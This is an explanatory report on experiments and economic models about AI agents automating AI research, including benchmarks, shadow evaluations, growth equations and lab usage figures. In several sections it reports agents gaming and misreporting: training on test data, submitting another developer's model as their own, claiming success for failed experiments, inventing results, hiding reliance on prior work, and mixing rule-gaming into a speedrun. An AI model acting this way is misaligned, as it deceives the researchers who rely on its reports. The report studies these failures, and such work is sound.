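These experiments show that agents can propose, program and test ideas for days at low cost once people have defined success. They are weaker evidence about research in general, because defining success clearly is often the hard part. Anthropic says it chose the April problem because it was unusually well suited to automation.

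Agents can also do well on a narrow target but poorly on a broad one. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gave agents ten hours on one GPU to train a raw language model to do well on a chosen benchmark. One agent brought a Gemma model to 89% on a test of using software tools, compared with 67% for Google's own version. But across four models and seven benchmarks, the best agent averaged 23.2%, compared with 51.1% for the developers' own versions. Some agents also trained their models on the test data or submitted a developer's finished model as their own.

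The developers used far more computing power and trained their models for many purposes, so neither comparison is entirely fair. The agents were also improving quickly. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, scored 9.9%, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached the 23.2% within about half a year. Current models would probably do better.

People also have to foresee how a high score could be misleading. In another part of the August study, twelve agents spent a week fixing ten safety problems in a model with 32 billion parameters. The highest-scoring version reached 48 out of 100, but it refused too many harmless requests. The researchers had expected this and added a check that ruled that version out. The best version that passed scored only 22. Researchers can add such checks only for side effects they have thought of, and new or very rare failures may have no benchmark at all.

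Anthropic suggests that making many attempts could compensate for the models' lack of research taste, the sense of which ideas are worth trying. The April results give this some support, since agents succeeded with several ideas that the researchers had expected to fail. But trying many ideas only helps if the score separates good ideas from bad ones. Even 453 scored methods were not enough for the teams that optimised a single jailbreak benchmark. In open-ended research, where no automatic score exists, a lab would need people or a screener to judge the ideas.

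## Experiments on open-ended AI research

In open-ended research, an agent has to choose an idea, decide what evidence would settle the question and notice when an approach has failed. Several studies from 2026 left some or all of these decisions to agents. The agents did most of the engineering well, but they seldom found anything that experts valued, and some of them presented failed methods as successes.

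### Tests against unseen human papers

Owen and Bye built InnovationEval, their test for Epoch AI, around a human discovery that the agents had never seen. The agents had to invent a post-training technique, a way to improve a language model after its initial training on large amounts of text. The human discovery was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model learns from its previous mistakes. Distillation normally trains one model on another's outputs, but in self-distillation the same model is both teacher and student.

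Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access. Fable 5's technique did not improve on the existing baseline. On a generous assessment, Sol's technique achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but made training much slower. When Owen and Bye compared scores at similar training times and left out gains from outside the task's scope, only 15% remained. Sol seems to have got even that by copying older methods it had access to.

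In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents a less defined goal. They gave an agent the central question of a paper that was not yet public, had it write its own paper, and asked the original authors to review the result as a conference submission. They call this a shadow evaluation. The agent cannot look up the answer, and the reviewers have already spent months on the same question.

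The two questions came from submissions to NeurIPS 2026. One was whether people can measure and control a language model's personality traits by changing its weights. The other was how to build a detector that warns when a model for tabular data has become less accurate on new data. Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each question, $3,000 for model fees and separate credits for GPUs. It could search the web, delegate work to other agents and send drafts to four AI reviewers.

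The authors gave the personality paper 2 out of 6 and the detector paper 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. Both reviewers were confident in their verdicts.

The agents nevertheless completed the engineering. They ran hundreds of experiments, repaired crashing GPU machines and produced complete papers. People had to fix one bug in the software that connected the model to its tools. They also extended the deadline by a day and asked for clearer writing. Before the runs, 9 of 11 surveyed collaborators expected the agent to get stuck in errors it could not resolve.

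### Choosing ideas

In the shadow evaluations, both human authors found the agents' first ideas reasonable and similar to their own early approaches, so these ideas were not the main problem. One agent also found that training a model only on the style of misaligned answers did not make it misbehave more broadly, a minor result that interested the reviewers.

*Can Frontier Auto Researchers Reconstruct Human Research Decisions in AI?* (Si, Chu and colleagues, 2026), a larger study, found bigger differences between agents' choices and people's. The researchers split each of 152 papers that ICLR had selected for talks into three stages. At each stage, an agent received the human researchers' starting material, so an unusual idea at one stage could not affect its scores at later stages. A language model then checked how many elements of the human version appeared in the agent's version, a measure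 the researchers call AutoHRS.

| Stage | What the agent received | Similarity to the human version (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Idea | Earlier papers and a broad topic | 0.29 for the best idea per paper, 0.15 for all ideas |
| Experiment plan | The human idea | 0.36 |
| Written paper | The human idea, plan and findings | 0.65 |

The agent came closest to the human version when people had already made most of the decisions. Its best ideas matched 42% of the elements that described the research problem, but only 12% of those that described the method. GPT-6 Astra classified 78.4% of the ideas as combinations of parts of the papers supplied. People checked 20 cases by hand and found this pattern in 17 of the agent's ideas and in none of the corresponding human ones. Similarly, few of the agents' papers in the 936-agent study introduced anything new. The agent's experiment plans also tended to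 use common models and standard metrics, even when the question called for something more specific.

AutoHRS measures similarity, though, not quality. The same literature can lead to several good ideas, and an agent would score badly for a good idea the human authors had not thought of. The study also used Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older model, because its training data ended before the papers appeared. A current model would probably do better, but its training data might include the papers.

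### When an idea fails

Most of the problems in the shadow evaluations began after the first experiments gave disappointing results. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) reports five recurring failures, which the team identified by analysing the logs for over a hundred hours.

The agents had poor judgement about what a publishable claim requires. The detector agent tried a handful of signals from inside the model, found that none worked well, and concluded that no such signal could help. Viet Nguyen, one of the human paper's authors, called this "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy".

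The agents also responded to criticism without much creativity. The AI reviewers raised many of the objections that the experts later made, including the one about the detector agent's conclusion, but the agents narrowed their claims and added caveats instead of designing a better experiment. An AI reviewer complained that the personality paper contained "a 40-line hedged block that argues with hypothetical reviewers".

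Backtracking was a related weakness. The detector agent considered six approaches and rejected them all within fourteen hours. It used the remaining time, more than 100 hours, to write a paper about the negative result and take it through ten rounds of review and revision, none of which ended in acceptance. It never restarted the project with a fresh agent that had no information about the failed approaches, although it could have.

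The agents managed their time and money badly. The personality agent planned to explore for 42 hours but settled on a method after five. Both agents left more than half of their model budget unspent, and one declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own reviewer had rejected the paper again.

Finally, they lost track of their instructions. Both papers ran onto a tenth page despite a nine-page limit, so NeurIPS would have rejected them without review.

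Kirgis and colleagues repeated the detector task with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's agent software, and saw nearly all the same failures. Sol made the opposite budgeting mistake, spending the full $3,000 in just over two days. It did find a dataset with real changes to test its detector on, whereas Opus 4.8 had relied mainly on artificial ones. The repeat makes it less likely that the original software caused the failures. Some experts in Huxiu's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), a Chinese version of a Nature news story, still thought that software with stricter controls could fix part of the problem. Kirgis and colleagues had earlier asked Fable 5 to improve the software, but it made sweeping changes based on a single example and did not solve the underlying problems.

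Poor implementation can also make a good idea look bad. While Owen and Bye were finishing their study, newer models came out that had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. One of them, Claude Fable 5.1, started implementing SDPO but gave up after several negative experiments, even though people had already shown that it worked. Fable 5 also fell short of the original result when Owen and Bye gave it the paper. If a loop's archive recorded such an attempt as evidence against the idea, it would steer later attempts away from a good method.

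Sometimes an agent doesn't test the planned idea. Trehan and Chopra (2026), in *Why LLMs Aren’t Scientists Yet*, describe four attempts to turn an idea into a paper with little human help. Gemini 2.5 Pro generated and planned the projects, and Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 wrote the code. In one attempt, training hit a time limit after 1% of its steps, and the coding agent replaced the planned method with a simpler one. That attempt and two others failed. The fourth produced a paper, accepted by the Agents4Science conference, on why a method for detecting jailbreaks does not work.

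The system generated up to 15 ideas in each of three fields, language models ranked them, and the researchers consulted the source papers' authors before choosing four. This demanding selection did not prevent three failures, so a lab that screens ideas in advance would still have to check what its agents did with them.

### Claims of success

In InnovationEval, the agents' write-ups were misleading even apart from the reruns described earlier. Both agents explained in detail mechanisms that had little effect. They barely acknowledged existing work, even where their own reasoning showed that they had built on it. GPT-6 Astra, another of the newer models, got the highest score with a method based on a partial version of SDPO, but did not mention SDPO, although it had searched the starting code for that name. Owen and Bye don't call the original write-ups directly untrue, and they could not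 tell how much of the score inflation came from deliberate cheating, confusion or incoherent behaviour.

Trehan and Chopra's agents made cruder claims, repeatedly reporting success when an experiment had plainly failed. In one case, the system went on to test its hypothesis even though the baseline was performing 95% below its established level, which made any comparison meaningless. When writing papers, Claude described the work as the first of its kind regardless of the results.

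The evaluation stage did not reliably catch these failures, even though it used a model from a different company. According to Trehan and Chopra, this was because the evaluator, Gemini 2.5 Pro, read the coding agent's reports instead of the raw logs. People, rather than the system's own revision process, ended most of the failed experiments.

The shadow evaluations are an important exception, because Kirgis and colleagues found no significant reward hacking in them. The agents dropped attractive claims that their experiments did not support. In five cases, a subordinate agent invented or misrepresented a result, but the lead agent, which had instructions to double-check, caught it each time.

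The difference may be due to the agents' goals. In InnovationEval, an agent could raise its score by rerunning the same training, while in the shadow evaluations the task was to write a paper that would satisfy reviewers. Still, the detector agent overclaimed when it drew a general conclusion from a few failed tests.

### More attempts with a weak screener

Two rejected papers are too few to estimate reliably how often such attempts succeed. The success rate could be close to zero or as high as 78% (at the 95% confidence level). A large loop could work even with a low success rate. Model fees for Opus 4.8 were about $1,000 to $1,200 per paper. If 1% of attempts produced a good paper, a frontier lab could easily afford the $100,000 to $120,000 in model fees, plus the cost of GPUs, for each good paper.

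Some evidence suggests that agents succeed, but rarely. In *ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026), an agent beat a published method that the ICML conference had highlighted in one run, but agents could not do this reliably.

The lab would also have to recognise the one good paper among a hundred. A careful review of the kind Kirgis and colleagues used takes an expert days, so experts could not review every attempt this way. In AutoHRS, taking the best idea for each paper nearly doubled the similarity score, from 0.15 to 0.29, but the researchers identified the best idea by comparing it with the human answer, which a lab working on a new question would not have.

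The AI reviewers in the shadow evaluations give limited reason for optimism. The agents' own reviewer never accepted a draft, but both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have done equally well. The Stanford Agentic Reviewer, the most lenient of the four, recommended accepting early drafts. Both agents gave that recommendation too much weight and cited it in their final reports.

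A weak screener is probably most likely to pass a confident report of a false success. The shadow papers were dense, heavily hedged and mostly negative, whereas the InnovationEval write-ups described apparent improvements and new mechanisms. A screener that read only the text would have good reason to prefer the InnovationEval write-ups, although the shadow papers were more honest. None of these studies tested a weaker screener on both, but the cheap judge Jev had trouble with elaborate wrong answers, which is consistent with this. More attempts would produce more false successes, and any that people missed could mislead later attempts.

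Rejecting every attempt that contains an inflated claim would also discard some real improvements. *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming* describes a contest to train a small image classifier as fast as possible. Fable cut the time from 1.98 to 1.828 seconds with a legitimate new technique, but it mixed this with changes that gamed the rules, and people had to regrade much of its work. A lab would have to test each change separately to keep the real gain.

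### How far the results apply

InnovationEval covers one discovery and the shadow evaluations cover two questions, with one main run for each model or question. Trehan and Chopra ran each idea only once or twice. None of these studies shows what would happen if a lab attempted the same question a thousand times. In November 2026, Radar Digital's *FrontierML* reported a similar result from a wider test. All five models fell below the target on a set of 25 machine-learning research tasks, though the agents had only 12 hours per task.

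The shadow evaluations may also be somewhat harsh. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. The agents had to submit a paper and could not just report that they had found nothing. Some members of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. The team discloses this and has released the reviews and much of the underlying material so others can check its interpretation.

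Labs have stronger models than the ones in these tests. Owen and Bye say that recent models score far better than models from a year earlier would have. Kirgis and colleagues could not test Fable 5 because Anthropic had limited its abilities in frontier AI research. If Owen and Bye used the same limited version, their result may understate what Anthropic's own researchers can get from the model.

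It is also uncertain how much these failures would slow a lab down. Kirgis and colleagues point out that nobody knows how much of frontier AI development depends on open-ended research and how much consists of improving well-defined scores. If improving scores matters more, agents could speed up AI progress considerably without being able to write a good paper on their own.

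## Models of whether faster research feeds on itself

AI could speed up a lab's research once and leave it at a faster but steady pace, or each new AI model could speed up the work on the next. Economic models show what each outcome would require, but researchers can still only guess at some of the most important numbers.

### The slowest step

Suppose a research cycle takes ten days, and people spend two of them reviewing results. If AI makes everything else ten times faster, the other eight days shrink to 0.8 and the whole cycle takes 2.8 days, a speed-up of about 3.6. Even if everything else took no time, the cycle would still take two days, so the speed-up could not exceed 5. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law.

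Faster research also gives people more to read. If the larger output doubles the review time to four days, the cycle takes 4.8 days and the speed-up falls to 2.1. A screener that cut review to one day would raise the speed-up to 5.6. But the AI Scientist's reviewer, at its measured accuracy, would still send people about half of all attempts.

Review may not be the only slow step. If three of the other eight days are training runs that AI cannot shorten, the cycle takes 5.5 days and the speed-up is only 1.8-fold. *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Benjamin Jones, 2025) treats such bottlenecks as a general feature of research. In its model, AI's effect on a field depends on the share of tasks AI performs, how productive it is at them, and how strong the remaining bottlenecks are.

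### The feedback condition

A speed-up of 3.6 is a one-off gain unless the faster research also improves the AI that does it. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, study this feedback with a growth equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. In a simple form, it is:

growth rate of A = c × R^λ × A^(−β)

A is software efficiency, which doubles when a lab needs half as much computing power to train a model to the same level. R is research effort, which combines people, AI and computing power for experiments, and c is a constant.

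The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra effort helps at a given moment. Doubling the effort doubles the growth rate if λ is 1, but raises it by only 41% if λ is 0.5. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, explains that extra effort can add little because, while two factories make twice as many goods as one, two research teams may have the same idea, and the second copy is mostly worthless. A loop with thousands of similar agents is especially prone to this duplication, as Anthropic found when agents without separate directions converged on a few ideas.

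The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly improvements become harder to find. If β is 1, each doubling of efficiency halves the growth rate unless effort rises too.

Suppose AI makes research effort proportional to efficiency, so that R doubles whenever A does. The growth rate is then proportional to A^(λ−β), which rises if λ is larger than β and falls if λ is smaller. With λ at 0.8 and β at 0.5, each doubling of efficiency raises the growth rate by 23%. If the first doubling takes a year, the next takes about ten months, and efficiency reaches infinity in the equation after 5.3 years, though in reality something else would run short first. With λ at 0.5 and β at 0.8, each doubling takes 23% longer than the one before.

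Cunningham and colleagues call the first case self-sustaining acceleration, because progress keeps speeding up without more staff or computing power. Automating all research would not guarantee it, since the difficulty of finding new ideas could grow faster than AI improved. Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, who co-wrote the paper, presented it in a July note for METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models. They say they avoided "recursive self-improvement" as a technical term because some people use it for any feedback and others only for explosive or fully autonomous growth.

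### How strong the feedback is

When progress is steady, λ/β equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that both have roughly tripled each year, which makes the ratio about 1. The extra effort has therefore roughly offset the extra difficulty.

The outcome then depends on whether AI raises research effort in proportion to efficiency. Whitfill and Cunningham consider the effect of better models on the rate of algorithmic progress the most uncertain relationship in their model. They use the Epoch Capabilities Index to estimate the increase in research effort this would require. Doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's score, so research effort would have to double over those 4.5 points, or rise by roughly 15% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so by this estimate, Anthropic would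 have reached the threshold if switching models had made its research 15% more productive.

The available evidence suggests a smaller effect. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's staff have since reported a fourfold uplift, which works out at 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. The figure also covers only people's work, which is one part of research effort.

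But 9% is an average over more than a year, and the effect has probably been growing. If the whole gain had come in the last eight points, it would exceed the threshold. The threshold also depends heavily on how fast software efficiency has been improving, and the estimates the paper collects differ widely. The table applies the paper's method to four of them, assuming each time that research effort triples every year.

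| Yearly growth in software efficiency | What the estimate covers | λ/β | Rise in research effort needed per index point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | Initial training on text, at the largest scale | 0.8 | 18% |
| 3 times | Initial training on text | 1.0 | 15% |
| 3.5 times | All stages of training | 1.1 | 13% |
| 10 times | All stages of training | 2.1 | 7% |

With the highest estimate, 9% per point would already be enough to reach the threshold. But research effort may have grown faster than the paper assumes, which would raise the threshold. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing power used by internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Whitfill and Cunningham describe their calibration as a very loose first draft and say they cannot rule out a rapid and extended acceleration. That is fair, since plausible inputs put the result on either side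 of the threshold.

Feedback below the threshold would still speed up progress. According to the same equation, 9% per point would eventually make efficiency grow 2.3 times as fast as it would without feedback, as long as staff and computing power kept growing at their old rates. Growth would then stay at that higher rate.

AI may also improve some parts of the software and not others. If code already uses half of a chip's capacity, even perfect optimisation can only double its speed. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to verify, such as making models run faster, and less with new architectures. Gains in those areas would then speed up progress temporarily, until the parts that AI had not improved limited it.

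Returns may diminish particularly quickly when a loop makes more attempts with the same model. In a METR experiment that the paper describes, agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. They found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress roughly levelled off at a few thousand dollars per run. Each 1% speedup from human contributors cost about $2,500, but additional spending on them kept producing improvements for longer. A larger loop may therefore add much less to research effort than a better generator would.

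### From more code to more research

Kwa (2026), in another METR note, tried to infer how much AI helps researchers without relying on their own impressions. Anthropic had reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Code is only part of research, so the gain in useful output must be smaller. If coding took up a share s of a researcher's time before AI, a standard economic model gives:

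researcher uplift = (increase in code)^s

If a researcher spends half their time on coding, the uplift is the square root of 8, or 2.8, so they produce in one day what used to take 2.8 days.

Kwa shows that the uplift hardly depends on how well extra code can make up for a lack of other work, such as thinking and planning experiments. It is between 2.75 and 2.9 whether code is a poor substitute or a good one. If code is a poor substitute, researchers will spend less time on it, so AI must have made coding at least 23 times faster for them to produce eight times as much. If it is a good substitute, they will spend most of their time on it, and a speed-up of about five is enough.

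The share of time spent on coding matters far more. The formula gives an uplift of 1.9 if the share was 30%, and 4.3 if it was 70%. Kwa chose 50% because it was roughly the median of what the people he asked found reasonable.

The estimate also assumes that the new code is as useful per line as the old and that researchers divide their time sensibly. AI may write longer code for the same function, or people may use it to build tools they barely need. If AI has sped up low-stakes code more than important code, the uplift falls from the original 2.8 to between 2.3 and 2.7. If the code is also 1.8 times as long for the same function, the uplift falls to about 2. Kwa's central estimate is 2.5. However, he assumed that AI gave no help outside coding, and a 30% gain there would raise the original 2.8 to 3.2. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

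If computing power stays the same, an uplift of 2.5 makes a lab's research advance less than 2.5 times as fast. Kwa uses a formula from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45. Under this formula, an uplift of 2.8 speeds up research by a factor of 1.8, and researchers would have to become 3.5 times as productive to double the pace. The formula also lowers the feedback estimate from 9% to 5% per index point, because a fourfold uplift would raise total research effort only 2.1 times.

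### Computing power as the other bottleneck

*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) estimates how much labour uplift it would take to double the overall pace of AI progress. Larger training runs account for some of that progress, so software efficiency would have to improve two to three times as fast to double the total. If labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, the labour uplift needed is the square of that speedup, or four- to ninefold. Sustaining the new pace takes still more as the easier ideas run out, and Cotra's rough guess for late 2026 is tenfold. Kwa's figure of 2.5 applies to a period several months earlier, but the gap between the two shows how much more uplift AI would need to double the pace through labour alone.

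Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company with faster researchers has a strong incentive to buy more computing power for their experiments. He calculates that AI accounts for less than half of Anthropic's recent acceleration once this growth in computing power is counted, compared with METR's estimate of 80%.

*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), by Anthropic's chief science officer, gives the best evidence that progress does not depend mainly on ever larger training runs. Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations, fewer than outsiders had usually estimated. Kaplan also compared Claude models' pretraining loss, a measure of how well they predict text before any further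 training. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report on the post, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Large-scale reinforcement learning can produce such gains without changing the pretraining loss.

Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, expects progress to speed up further as AI does more of the work on algorithms, even if training runs hardly grow, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*. OpenAI credits the unusually fast improvement in its pretraining loss in 2026 mainly to long-term investment in research and computing power and only partly to automation, Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports.

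The size of a final training run is a poor guide to how much computing power a lab needed to discover the method behind it. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final training runs used only 10% of OpenAI's research computing power in 2024, while the rest went to experiments and other training that never directly reached a product. Kaplan, too, calls computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research. His account therefore weakens the case for a bottleneck in training, but not for one in experiments.

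That second bottleneck is less severe if more or better thinking can replace experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, studied this using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, but Cunningham and colleagues consider the findings inconclusive. One open question is whether experiments must get larger as models do. If a lab can test ideas on small models, a fixed supply of chips will support more and more experiments as efficiency improves.

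Small tests can mislead, though, because some algorithms help only at large scale. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a hypothetical example of a method that saves 10% in a small training run but makes a very large one four times as efficient. A loop that tested this method on small models could easily discard it. If much past progress came from such methods, software would improve less once training runs stopped growing. Davidson accepts the objection but thinks its effect is small, because AI companies probably measure their progress over a few months, during which the scale of training changes little. Cunningham and colleagues add that labs may have found large-scale methods because they were building large models, and that a lab short of computing power might look for other methods.

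The economic gains from better AI can also pay for more computing power. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models this feedback along with improvements that pass from one field of research to another. In a simple simulation, full automation of software research and 5% automation elsewhere led to infinite growth within six years. The result depends on how fast automation spreads, and building chip factories and power plants takes much longer than writing code.

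### Losses and delays in the loop

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) derives a similar threshold. Its "reproduction number" is the strength of the feedback divided by the rate at which progress gets harder, and improvements build on one another only if this number is above 1. The research process affects the strength of the feedback, which depends partly on how much of AI's potential contribution survives testing and review and reaches the next model.

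A weak screener could therefore determine whether the acceleration lasts. Suppose a lab that could review everything would have a reproduction number of 1.2. If its screener lost a fifth of the value by rejecting good attempts, the number would fall to 0.96 and the acceleration would fade. Without a screener, however, people might review so few attempts that the lab would lose even more of the value.

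The time needed to build a new model also limits growth. If the reproduction number is 1.5 and each model takes six months to develop, an initial gain can grow by at most half every six months, however many experiments the lab runs in that time. In Burtsev's basic model, more staff and computing power can speed up progress without changing the reproduction number. Rapid progress therefore does not prove self-amplification, and a lab could cross the threshold before any acceleration was visible. To tell whether progress is amplifying itself, researchers would have to measure, over several generations of models, how much each one adds to research and how much harder the next improvement has become.

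## Usage records and staff surveys from inside the labs

The growth models depend on how much AI adds to a lab's research, and only the labs have the records to estimate this. In 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each published some of these records. Most of the figures measure inputs, such as the value of the agent work researchers use, or activity, such as lines of code and hours of running time. Few measure results, meaning finished tasks, new methods or better models.

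### Agent use at OpenAI

OpenAI published detailed reports in September and November 2026. It says its median researcher's use of agents in October was worth $2,400 a day at the prices it charges customers. One researcher in ten used at least $23,000 a day that month. The median was $1,500 in September, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, and just over $600 in mid-August.

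This figure measures an input. Anthropic's study of ten alignment failures assumed that a researcher costs $150 an hour, or $1,200 for an eight-hour day. At that rate, a typical researcher's agents would cost twice as much as the researcher. But OpenAI's own costs are probably well below its list prices. The total also rises when researchers switch to a more expensive model, even if they give it no more work.

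Agent activity at OpenAI, measured by running time, rose between August and October. In mid-August, the company's agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day that a person worked. By October, they averaged 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher per calendar day, 11 times as much as in May, Infobae reports. That is roughly two agents running around the clock for each researcher. For someone who works five days a week, 5.7 per calendar day is about 8 per working day, so the increase since August was larger than the two published numbers suggest.

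An agent can run for hours because it is making progress or because it is stuck. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that OpenAI has not shown that 3.1 times the running time produces 3.1 times the science. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents* describes a 124-fold rise since December in the "output" of OpenAI's typical research employee, which probably refers to the text and code that the employee's agents generated rather than scientific results.

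The number of experiments per active experimenter also reached a record in August. Experiment counts are a closer measure of research than running time, but OpenAI's computing power had grown too, so agents may not account for the whole increase. That month, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra models for security reasons. Over the following week, the chips allocated to them in one group of training workloads fell by 59%, and about 85% of the freed capacity went to other models, which suggests that computing power was scarce. If researchers already have more experiments than their chips can run, using agents to prepare experiments faster will partly just lengthen the queue.

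A fall in requests for human help is more convincing evidence that the agents are useful. OpenAI found that researchers were posting less in one of its main internal technical support channels, and it knew of no other human-run channel that had taken over the questions. Attendance fell at several teams' troubleshooting office hours, and one team stopped holding them.

### Success rates and the mix of tasks

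OpenAI also measured outcomes, though only for single tasks. From March to October, the estimated share of tasks that agents completed on their own rose from 23% to 46% for two-to-four-hour tasks and from 13% to 35% for four-to-eight-hour tasks. The hours are estimates of how long a person would need. In its September analysis, OpenAI had an AI agent judge the outcomes and left out sessions with uncertain outcomes.

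The success rate varied greatly by type of work. The table combines figures from OpenAI, TechRadar's article and a Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

| Work | Level of detail | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | Specific task | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | Specific task | 72% |
| Communication | Broad category | 69% |
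| Analysis | Broad category | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | Broad category | 43% |
| Launching training runs | Specific task | 35% |
| Building environments to train and test models | Specific task | 29% |
| Writing the software that runs finished models | Specific task | 25% |

These differences make the trend hard to interpret, because researchers choose what to delegate. If in one month they give agents 20 monitoring tasks and 80 tasks of the kind at the bottom of the table, the overall success rate is 36%. If they later delegate 60 monitoring tasks and 40 of the harder kind, the rate rises to 57% even though the agents have not improved.

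OpenAI warns that its mix of tasks changed. Between January and August, agent use grew notably in technical help and monitoring, the two tasks with the highest success rates, which probably raised the average success rate. But researchers may also have started to delegate harder problems of the same length as they came to trust the agents, which would have lowered it. The published figures do not show how much of the increase came from better agents.

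A lab can avoid this problem by giving every new model the same task. Anthropic has each of its models speed up the same code for training a small AI model, a task that a program can score. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average, and in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. Anthropic cautions that the size of the speed-up depends on how inefficient the original code was, and that the same speed-up does not apply to real training runs.

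Success rates from different labs are not comparable either. Anthropic reported in June that Claude succeeded at 76% of its staff's most open-ended coding tasks, up 50 percentage points in six months. Another copy of Claude judged the sessions and counted only those without corrections as successes. The figure is much higher than OpenAI's, but the two companies used different tasks, categories and judges.

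The time saved also depends on how long it takes to instruct the agent and check its work. Suppose a task would take a researcher three hours, and she spends half an hour instructing the agent and checking its result. If it fails, she does the task herself. At a 23% success rate, she needs 2.8 hours on average, so she saves almost nothing. At 46%, she needs 2.1 hours and saves 29%. If the instructions and checking take a full hour instead, the saving at 46% drops to 13%, and at 23% she loses time. These figures assume that she notices every failure.

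Agents are reliable only on much shorter tasks than benchmarks suggest. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam estimates from the companies' records that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure already allows for unclear requests and faulty tools. Extrapolations from benchmarks give task lengths 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. Part of the gap exists because benchmark times come from generally skilled programmers, and an expert in the particular field can be up to ten times as fast. Even after a full tenfold correction, the benchmark figures are still three or four times as long. Internal records are therefore a better guide to what agents can do unsupervised in a lab's own systems, although a fixed benchmark is better for tracking progress over time.

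In September, OpenAI said it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which can handle well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher up to a few days. A month later, agents working alone still failed at most tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. The two statements are compatible because OpenAI's intern still needs people to direct it.

### Who had the main ideas

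OpenAI also asked researchers where the main ideas behind its recent models had come from. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September, they credited people with all the main ideas they named, though AI models had helped to carry them out. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, researchers who worked on pretraining said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex. One credited Codex with key insights. Another had come up with the main idea alone, but it worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring credited people with every idea they named for both models.

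This is some of the most direct evidence of recursion from any lab, because it describes an AI system contributing to the design of a later model. But it comes from interviews, and credit for an idea is hard to divide after a long conversation. The interviews also did not measure how much the ideas improved the later model.

The interviewed researchers thought that agents still lacked research taste and complained about "AI slop" that people had to review closely before using it at a larger scale. Work that looked finished could contain mistakes that took a lot of correcting. But one researcher had "no confidence" that the human advantage in ideas would last, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

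OpenAI found that planning makes up very little of what agents write, but this share is a weaker guide to their influence than it seems. An agent can suggest a research direction in one sentence, while the code to test it may run to thousands of lines.

Anthropic tested research judgement more directly, using 129 moments from real sessions in which a researcher had taken an unhelpful detour. Claude models saw the work up to that point and proposed a next step. Another copy of Claude, which knew how the session had ended, compared each proposal with what the researcher had done. The best model in November 2025 won 51% of these comparisons, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026. But Anthropic had chosen these moments because the researcher had gone wrong. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had made a strong choice, the models won only about 20%. Models could therefore be useful for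 questioning a researcher's plan, but a researcher who always followed their advice would often give up a better idea.

### Anthropic's code and its automated reviewer

By May 2026, Claude had written more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, compared with a few percent before February 2025. The company's leaders have put the share at 90% or more, but their figure includes scripts and experimental code. Google's chief executive said in April that AI generated 75% of the company's new code, up from 25% in 2024, according to Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company's new code is AI-generated* (2026). These figures measure activity rather than productivity. Anthropic also reports an eightfold increase in code per engineer, which it calls "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain."

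After human code review became a bottleneck, Anthropic had an automated Claude reviewer check every proposed code change for bugs and security flaws. The company then tested the reviewer on the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. The reviewer would have caught about a third of those bugs before they reached users.

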